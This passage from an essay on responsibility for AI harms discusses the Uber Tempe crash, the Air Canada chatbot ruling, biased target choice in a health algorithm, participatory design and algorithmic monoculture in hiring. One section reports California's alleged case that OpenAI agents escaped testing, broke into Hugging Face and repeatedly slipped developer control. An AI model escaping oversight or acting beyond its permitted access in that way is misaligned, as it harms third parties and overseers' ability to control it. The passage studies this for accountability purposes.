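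Only the active responsibility gap is purely forward-looking, and it is also the one a company can do the most about before anyone gets hurt.

### Gaps that organisations make

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace responsibility gaps to organisational, legal and social causes as well as technical ones, and they argue that gaps can occur even with systems that don't learn. This supports a common reply to Matthias, that many gaps come from how people have arranged the work. Suppose the clerk can't explain the refusal because the bank signed a contract that lets the developer keep the scoring method secret. The bank could have asked for different terms. Or suppose nobody noticed the wrongful refusals because no manager had the job of counting them, a gap that would close if somebody were given that job.

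The reply works well for the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. It works less well where a model is so complex that even its developer can't explain a particular output, because reorganisation can't produce an explanation that nobody has. Even then, someone decides whether to use the model for a purpose where people are entitled to an explanation.

Stahl thinks assigning duties one at a time is not enough. In his example of fraud detection in finance, a programmer is responsible for the quality of the code and perhaps for reducing bias, the software company for its contracts and for obeying data protection law, and a financial regulator for setting and enforcing requirements. These responsibilities overlap and depend on one another. If the regulator never asks about wrongful refusals, the company may not give the programmer time to look for them.

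Stahl therefore treats AI as an "ecosystem" of people, organisations and technology. He calls an ecosystem responsible if its arrangements ensure that somebody answers for what happens in it. The ecosystem can't itself be to blame, because it lacks awareness and the other qualities of a responsible subject. He uses the term "meta-responsibility" for the work of keeping the separate responsibilities consistent. This work requires clear limits in time, place and technology, enough shared knowledge for people to do their parts, and a form of governance that can adapt.

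No one in particular may end up responsible for the whole network. Stahl acknowledges part of this problem. He leaves open whether a responsible ecosystem needs a person or body to answer for it, and says his proposal is no panacea. The proposal seems more useful for finding missing duties than for deciding whom to blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by a division of Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

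The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and disregarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. Its developers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Its designers had included this delay in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. By the end of the delay, the car could not avoid the crash, and the designers had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe.

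Vasquez was looking down. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. It gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The findings on the company take up much more of the report:

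- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's test with a dummy pointed the same way.
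- About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In less than a year Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. There is no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.
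- The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, and it seldom checked whether she was doing it.

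Little of this involved the kind of unpredictability that concerned Matthias. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place is common in a city. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away. It also changed how the software tracks people. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber might not have thought of all of these measures before the crash, but it had already used two operators.

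Public authorities had also left duties unassigned. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. The federal government invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Stahl's wider view helps here because a review limited to Vasquez and Uber would have missed these gaps in oversight.

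### Who took the blame

The NTSB chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its finding of "probable cause" concerns how the crash happened and how to prevent another, though a newspaper reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on Vasquez.

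Prosecutors did have to decide whom to blame. The county attorney responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber and passed the decision to a colleague in a neighbouring county. The colleague found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019), and returned the case. The first office then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

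According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023), the driver's lawyer argued that putting her in the car alone had made a crash "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers also said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. This would have tied the company more closely to the immediate cause, but it conflicts with the NTSB's account and with her own statement to its investigators that she was using the car's control tablet. The tablet's data did not support her statement either.

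Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The company therefore paid compensation, but only its employee was held criminally responsible.

Elish had already discussed the crash as a possible "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident that they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's clearest example is the 2009 crash of an Air France flight from Brazil that killed 228 people. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. After that, only the pilot can officially fail, even though research shows that people are poor at taking control suddenly in an emergency.

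The idea fits Tempe only in part. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, so Vasquez had more control at the crucial moment than Elish's definition suggests. She also broke a rule she knew about. The technology was blamed too, since the NTSB criticized it at length and Uber had to stop testing in Arizona. The idea does fit the difference between the investigation and the prosecution. Blaming Vasquez was more incomplete than mistaken, because the NTSB described a chain of decisions by many people, while the criminal courts dealt with the person at the end of it.

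Operators don't always take the blame. Elish points out that in the Therac-25 case the technicians could not have known the machine was malfunctioning, and the manufacturer was already known to be at fault when the press began covering the story.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In a 2024 Canadian case there was no operator to blame, and the company's defence came close to blaming the software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was looking for a flight on Air Canada's website in November 2022. The site's chatbot suggested that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

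In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers ruled for Moffatt. He found that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He added that the airline was responsible for everything on its site, whether it came from an ordinary page or the chatbot (quoted in CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*).

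The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's description of the airline's argument. According to the law firm Lerners, the airline denied liability for information from any agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. That is less strange than claiming a chatbot is a separate legal entity, but more alarming, because it would also excuse an airline for what its human staff tell customers.

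Moffatt won $650.88 in damages under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed him a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue, the airline had been negligent in making it, and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. Rivers did not need to find out which employee or supplier had caused the error, so the problem of many hands did not arise. The airline's fault was that it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as quoted by Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate*, so it did not matter whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer.

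A small claims decision carries little weight as a precedent, and the facts were simple because the chatbot was on the airline's own website, giving information about the airline's own prices. Our shopper's case is harder, because the bank could say that it took reasonable care in choosing a reputable developer. But the ruling shows that a responsibility gap can disappear when we ask who should pay instead of who is to blame.

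### California's suit against OpenAI

A much larger case now depends on what a developer could have foreseen. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning harm to the public at large. The state still has to prove its allegations.

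The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards during these tests and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give investigators the details.

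According to the complaint, the models "do not behave predictably", but the attack was predictable. Both can be true, as with the dog in the playground. OpenAI might have been unable to predict which computers its agents would attack, or how, and still have known that agents with strong hacking skills could get out and attack something. If a court accepts this reasoning, a developer's knowledge that its system is unpredictable would be a reason to hold the developer responsible, whereas Matthias treated unpredictability as an excuse.

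OpenAI's responsibility depends largely on how many of the 80 incidents happened before the attack, since it could have taken only those as warnings. It also depends on whether OpenAI ignored the earlier signs or missed them. Ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to notice it, although a company with a duty to monitor its agents could be at fault either way.

The civil penalties would punish past conduct, while the injunction and the order to abate the nuisance would control what OpenAI does next. No human operator has taken the blame so far, and Bonta seems determined that the software won't be blamed either. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said, as quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). OpenAI told the same newspaper that it had improved safety since the summer. The state may ask why OpenAI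 did not make those improvements earlier, as one could ask of Uber. That would not settle the matter, because engineers sometimes learn what to fix only from the accident.

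## Choices made before anything is built

Before a bank builds a fraud detector, people at the bank decide whether to have one, whose payments it will score, what it will predict, and whether a customer can refuse it and ask for a person instead. An auditor who arrives after the release usually takes these decisions as given, and it is rarely part of the job to ask whether the bank needed a detector at all. The auditor can measure how often the detector is wrong, but only by the definition of fraud already chosen.

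*The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal about AI in public spaces, would require cities to write a charter before deploying any high-impact system. The charter would state the system's objectives, the uses it rules out and who has the right to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Using the system for a new purpose or population would require new approval. A similar charter for a bank might rule out using fraud scores to set interest rates, which could be tempting once every customer has a score.

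### Turning a goal into a target

Machine learning needs something measurable to predict, called the target, but an organisation's goals are seldom directly measurable. Translating a goal into a target is called "problem formulation". *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a lender that wants creditworthy customers and settles for predicting the chance that someone will miss a loan payment.

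Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody can easily measure how personable an applicant is, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales. Passi and Barocas give three ways in which such a choice can make a model unfair:

- The target may be unevenly spread across groups, even though another target would have served the business just as well with less disparity.
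- The records may measure the target less accurately for some groups. Arrests, for example, are a racially biased measure of crime.
- The target may be harder to predict for some groups from the available data, so those groups suffer more errors.

Biased records are the most difficult of these for an auditor because the test data usually come from the same records as the training data. A model that repeats the errors in those records will therefore look accurate.

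The paper also draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans. The team kept renegotiating the problem as it learned what the data and methods allowed, and it rarely discussed the moral side explicitly. This was one team at one company, but if others work the same way, an ethics meeting on the first day will come before many of the decisions that matter.

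### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target is the health algorithm that Ratti discusses, which rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its inputs, outputs and target, which outside researchers seldom can. They studied about 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Optum, a health services company, sold the algorithm, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

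American health systems used the software to choose patients for programmes that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At this hospital, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for consideration. Doctors decided about anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Cost looked like a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination by doctors, and long-standing distrust. As a result, software that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate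 how ill Black patients were.

Checking the software against its own target, the cost of care, would have revealed little wrong. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with medical records, which showed that Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

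To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a better algorithm would not necessarily reach the same figure.

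A second experiment showed that the cause was the choice of target. The researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
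| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding what it had been built to find, and had some success at finding the rest. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The company that made the original algorithm then found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to replace cost with a combination of cost and health, keeping the rest of the model the same, one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

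Human review of the scores raised the share of Black patients in the programme only slightly. They made up 19.2% of those who joined, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

This study checked a finished model, which shows that such checks can find a bad target if the checker has an independent measure of the goal. A team can also check the target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three targets using about 1,000 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified which would produce the least bias. The researchers knew from the earlier study which answer to expect, but a team choosing a target for the first time could run the same kind of test.

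### Knowing too little or acting too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, a bank can change the target of its fraud detector by editing a document before the system is built, but it doesn't yet know which customers will suffer. Two years later it can learn this from complaints, but by then it has a long contract with the developer and has reassigned the staff who used to review payments by hand.

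The health algorithm fits this dilemma only loosely. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less spending for the same level of need, so the developers needed someone who knew the literature more than they needed foresight. Changing the model later was not especially hard technically, but the industry's habit of judging such algorithms by how well they predicted cost had become entrenched. The Society of Actuaries used that measure when it compared ten widely used ones. Collingridge's dilemma is a real difficulty when effects are new, but it does little to excuse a team that hasn't asked what other people already know.

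Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation quote Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning easy to correct, and he advised against depending on a single technology or a few very large installations. A bank following this advice might refuse any contract that makes it hard to change supplier, and keep some staff who can review payments by hand. The advice is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong.

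### What responsible innovation asks of an AI team

The framework by Stilgoe and colleagues has four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The first three are ways for a team to learn more while change is still easy, and responsiveness is the ability to act on what it learns.

Anticipation means exploring what might happen, without claiming to predict what will. Runyon (2026), in *Human Layer of AI*, interviewed Faris Natour, a human rights adviser who runs workshops in which developers work through imaginary scenarios. One of his clients makes its product teams answer "What would a super villain do with this product?" For a fraud detector, a villain might work out how to get a rival shop's customers refused. The team also has to consider harms that nobody intends, such as a traveller being stranded abroad without a working card.

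Reflexivity means examining one's own purposes and assumptions. For the developers of the health algorithm, it would have meant asking why they treated low spending as a sign of good health. Genus and Stirling argue that this has to happen in public, because in private people are left to judge their own assumptions.

Inclusion means hearing from people outside the project. At the bank, these might be shopkeepers, call centre staff, and customers whose cards the old system declined. The team would have to talk to them before it chose the target, since afterwards they could comment only on details.

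Responsiveness means being able to change direction based on what the other three parts reveal. A team needs the time, money and authority to choose a different target or to stop. Without these, the other parts have little effect.

Genus and Stirling mainly criticise responsible innovation for paying too little attention to power. They argue that in practice it can become a way of deciding how to carry out an innovation that powerful organisations have already chosen. This criticism applies to many AI teams, which seldom choose their own projects. A team told to build a fraud detector could follow all four parts of the framework without asking whether texting the customer would stop most of the fraud.

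### Putting values into a system

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing a more hands-on method, value sensitive design, in the 1990s. The team identifies everyone with a stake in the product and the values at risk for each of them. It studies how those people use or encounter the technology, and it looks for technical features that support or obstruct the values. The team can revisit each of these steps in light of what it learns from the others. *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* (2019) recommends the method for embedding shared values in AI early and throughout development. *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, by Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen, applies it to AI in government.

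To know whether the method has worked, a team needs to know what it means for a system to embody a value. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes the values that designers intend, the values that a system embodies and the values that people realize by using it. On his account, a system embodies a value if it was designed for that value and, because of that design, using it properly promotes the value. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its designers intended it to, because it doesn't work. A bread knife can kill someone but doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it to kill.

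The health algorithm resembles the pacemaker. Its developers presumably wanted the sickest patients to get help, and they left race out of the inputs, but hospitals that used the software as intended still passed over sick people. A less comfortable consequence of Van de Poel's account is that the algorithm didn't embody racial injustice either, because nobody designed it for that. He discusses a similar case, a recommendation system that unintentionally narrows its users' view of the world, and argues that once a harm keeps recurring, the designers have an obligation to redesign the system. This seems enough for practical purposes, since the obligation doesn't depend on whether the harm counts as embodied.

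Learning systems may also change after release until they no longer promote the value their designers built in. Van de Poel calls this "disembodying" a value. A fraud detector that retrains itself on each day's payments could be fair in March but unfair by June. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that AI requires a modified form of value sensitive design. For the bank, this would mean deciding in advance how much the detector is allowed to change on its own and who will monitor it.

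Van de Poel also counts the people and rules around the software as part of the system, and redesigning a rule may be the easiest way to add a value. If the bank cares about fairness to customers, letting a clerk release a blocked payment might achieve more than another month of work on the model.

### Models with no fixed use

All these methods assume that the team knows what it is building and for whom. Developers of foundation models often don't, because they train a model once and their customers then adapt it to many purposes. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points out that these models are meant for an unlimited range of uses and come mostly from large companies that don't answer to any particular community. For example, shoppers can't help choose a fraud detector's target if the developer has never thought about fraud.

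The paper's solution is to involve people locally, where an organisation applies the model to a particular task. This works for many of the choices that matter. If the bank uses a general-purpose model to review payments, somebody still has to formulate the problem by writing instructions, in ordinary language, on what counts as suspicious. The deployer now does this work instead of the developer, and may not realise it.

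But the bank can't change decisions the developer has already made, such as which behaviour to reward in training. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports a related argument that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much control communities can have over foundation models. Developers can foresee a model's abilities without foreseeing every use. A model that is good at finding flaws in software will be as useful to a thief as to the bank's security staff, and its developer can know this before the model has any customers.

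### Who gets consulted, and about what

Recent research suggests that consultation is often a formality. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations to find out why they recommend involving people with a stake in a system. The reasons included sharing power over decisions, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. They also surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI, and interviewed ten of them. Companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules, and the researchers concluded that most of this involvement did not serve the aims in the guidance.

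The sample is not ideal, because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through a website for paid research participants that had no filter for AI practitioners. But the result is easy to explain. Ordinary software development already involves a lot of consultation with the customer. A company that sells fraud detectors will talk at length to the bank's fraud department, because the bank, not the shopper, pays for the product.

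Commercial pressure does not fully explain why participants have so little influence. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic articles on software projects, and most of those projects also gave participants no influence over the core objectives. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which experts define the problem and consult other people during a single phase. *Participatory AI* reports that most participation comes after developers have made the main decisions about a system's structure.

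Late consultation may be worse than none. Critics call consultation exercises "participation washing" when they, as *RelAItionship Building* (2025) puts it, "manufacture consent for decisions made undemocratically". *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, warns that such exercises can leave authority with those who already held it, or even make it look more legitimate. For example, a bank that had shown its finished detector to a panel of customers could respond to later complaints by saying it had consulted customers.

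Some projects, such as WeBuildAI, have done better. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations receiving donations worked together on its algorithm for distributing donations. *The Right to AI* (2025) includes it among nine examples of participation, but notes that people often find delayed consultation tokenistic. WeBuildAI could find its participants because they already belonged to the same network, an advantage that a bank lacks. A good test of any consultation is whether the participants could have changed the target or stopped the project. If they couldn't, the organisers should at least tell them so.

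### Deciding not to build

Stopping a project is the strongest power anyone has at the design stage. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these. Only 5% of the abandonments came at the proposal stage. Another 5% came during a pilot, as when Amsterdam dropped its welfare-fraud model, and 85% came after the system was in use.

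These figures can't show how often organisations reject an AI project at the start, because the database collects scandals and a project rejected that early doesn't cause one. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed people who work on AI. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects and five that the respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Respondents cited ethical concerns in only three of these 17 cases and development problems, such as poor data or poor performance, in 14. They also cited organisational problems and a shortage of resources in nine cases each.

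The survey suggests that organisations do stop projects early, mostly for reasons that have little to do with ethics. But it is tiny, and people may prefer to give a technical reason for dropping a project. Some of the reasons respondents gave also overlap with good ethical practice. One team dropped a system for identifying fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, partly because it couldn't measure what it wanted to predict. If the makers of the health algorithm had been as strict about measuring need, they would have had to look for a better target or stop the project.

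Most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to build. Guidance on responsible AI offers little help, since most toolkits assume that someone has already decided to build. An impact assessment (a documented examination of whom a system may affect and how) could in principle end in a refusal, but Natour told Runyon that the result is rarely a simple yes or no. More often the company goes ahead with safeguards or with preparations to pull back. Natour advises companies that want to release products, so he may see few outright refusals, but his account fits the survey. One respondent had warned a client that a system might invent details when summarizing leases, but the client still wanted to use AI.

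Not building is an option, but people with ethical objections seldom have the power to choose it. Chappidi and Singh suggest appealing to cost as well. A manager who is unmoved by a privacy objection may listen to an estimate of the legal bill, and this tactic can work at the proposal stage, when stopping is cheapest. Its weakness is that a harmful system may also be very profitable.

Refusing to build also has drawbacks, because a hospital without an algorithm still has to choose which patients to help. For the health algorithm, changing the target was probably better than abandoning the system. A decision to stop may not last, either. Several respondents said their organisations would reconsider if they had more time or staff, and others had found it cheaper to buy a similar system from someone else. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe after the fatal crash and later resumed operations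 in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations abandoning a system write down the conditions under which they would return to it. The people who objected could then hold the organisation to those conditions.

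## Harms to society that no single user suffers

A bank can choose a sensible target for its fraud detector, consult its customers and test the result, and still contribute to a harm that nobody at the bank can see. Suppose most banks in the country buy the same detector. A shopper whose card fails would normally try one from another bank, but now the second card fails too, because the same software scores both payments. This happens even though each bank acts as it would if it were the developer's only customer.

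### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest suffers. One example, face recognition that works badly on people of colour, can cause all three kinds:

- Individual harm happens to an identifiable person, such as a man whom the police stop because the software confused him with a suspect.
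- Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, in this case all the people of colour whom the system treats unfairly. They may be strangers to each other.
- Societal harm is damage to an interest that society as a whole holds. People of every colour, including those who never pass a camera, have an interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

Society as a whole also has an interest in elections and the rule of law. If a campaign uses AI to manipulate enough voters, the election result also affects people who never saw its messages. If officials approve an AI system's decisions without being able to check them, nobody is properly accountable for whether those decisions are lawful. This matters even to people who never deal with those officials.

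Smuha's category is useful because EU law relies mainly on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and they usually have to show that someone infringed their own rights or harmed them directly. A person who merely lives in a less equal country can't show that. A sceptic could reply that society consists of individuals, so an interest that everybody shares is still an individual interest, but the legal problem would remain even if that were right.

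### Why a review of one system misses it

A typical review examines one system, its deployer and its users. It can't catch some societal harms because each person suffers too little. If a news app makes each reader very slightly more hostile to the other political party, no reader is harmed enough to complain or sue, but a country full of such readers may be harder to govern. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. Readers may also not know that the app affected them, or may have accepted its terms because they like it. Their consent doesn't cover people who never use the app but are affected by the election result.

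Other harms accumulate. One official who relies too heavily on software does little damage to the rule of law, but thousands who do so for a decade may do a lot. By then it is hard to trace the damage to any particular system. The problem of many hands also gets worse, because many organisations contribute, each with many people involved.

Most of this behaviour is legal. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules mainly apply when something is unlawful or clearly harms an individual. The rules therefore do not cover the cumulative effects of lawful ranking and recommendation.

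Finally, a harm can arise because many organisations use the same tool, as with the banks. This kind of harm is the easiest to show with numbers.

### Five employers and one model

Suppose five employers each use software to screen job applicants, and each system wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If the five systems make their errors independently, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032%. If the employers share one model that gives all of them the same result for each applicant, the chance is 20%.

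| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants each employer wrongly rejects | 20% | 20% |
| Good applicants all five reject | 0.032% | 20% |
| Good applicants none of the five rejects | 32.8% | 80% |
| Average wrongful rejections per good applicant | 1 | 1 |

Out of 100,000 good applicants, 32 are rejected by all five employers if the models are independent, and 20,000 if the employers share one model. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same, but the shared model concentrates them on the same people, so most applicants are never wrongly rejected. This concentration matters because one rejection out of five is a nuisance, but five out of five can leave somebody without an income. An auditor who examines only one employer will find an error rate of 20% in both cases.

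*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can lose too. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as farmers may all plant the same crop. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Two human evaluators make independent errors, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same list. The firm that hires second then takes the second name on that list, without an independent evaluation of the remaining candidates.

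Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this result under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either must be better, on average, than the name below it. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then more likely to have missed the best person. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms had kept their human evaluators. A nearly perfect algorithm would not have this drawback, because its accuracy would make up for the lost independence.

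### What happened with one vendor

Real models fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that as systems share more components, such as training data, more people will be rejected by every employer, which it calls a "systemic failure". Several of the same researchers later tested this idea on real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), using about 4.2 million applications that people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk and speed of thought. Models trained on the results of employers' current staff then recommended 58% of applications on average, and a human was unlikely to look at the rest. Pymetrics had hundreds of models, but it reused each applicant's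 game results across applications for up to 330 days.

Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four, and among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If every application had independently had the average 42% chance of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. For every number of applications, the observed rate was also higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate.

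It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Some people may be weak candidates for every job they apply for, and employers deciding independently would have rejected them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' quality. They compared their data with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what chance predicts. But those researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to agree on who was weak, so the comparison may exaggerate the vendor's effect.

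In a simulation, Pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere they applied below 0.1%, applicants would have had to apply for about 25 positions of the kind that similar people applied for, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Pooling results can also hide a harm. In the same data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants across all positions, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers checked each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions broke the rule for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Most applicants had not stated their race, so these figures cover a minority of applicants. An auditor therefore has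 to examine each position to find discrimination, and follow applicants across employers to find people whom everyone rejects. The vendor had the records to do both, but each employer could see only its own applicants.

Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been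 independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and the models are now old. But the finding about accuracy suggests that better models won't necessarily make more varied choices.

### The number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that calculations like the one about five employers implicitly assume extra jobs. With a fixed pass mark, 99,968 of the 100,000 good applicants get at least one offer when the employers use independent models, and only 80,000 do when they share one. But using different software doesn't create the nearly 20,000 extra jobs needed to hire the additional applicants. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way.

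Their smallest example has three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If they rank separately, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The risk is one in three in both cases. With separate rankings, a candidate whom both firms rank second gets no job if the firms have different first choices.

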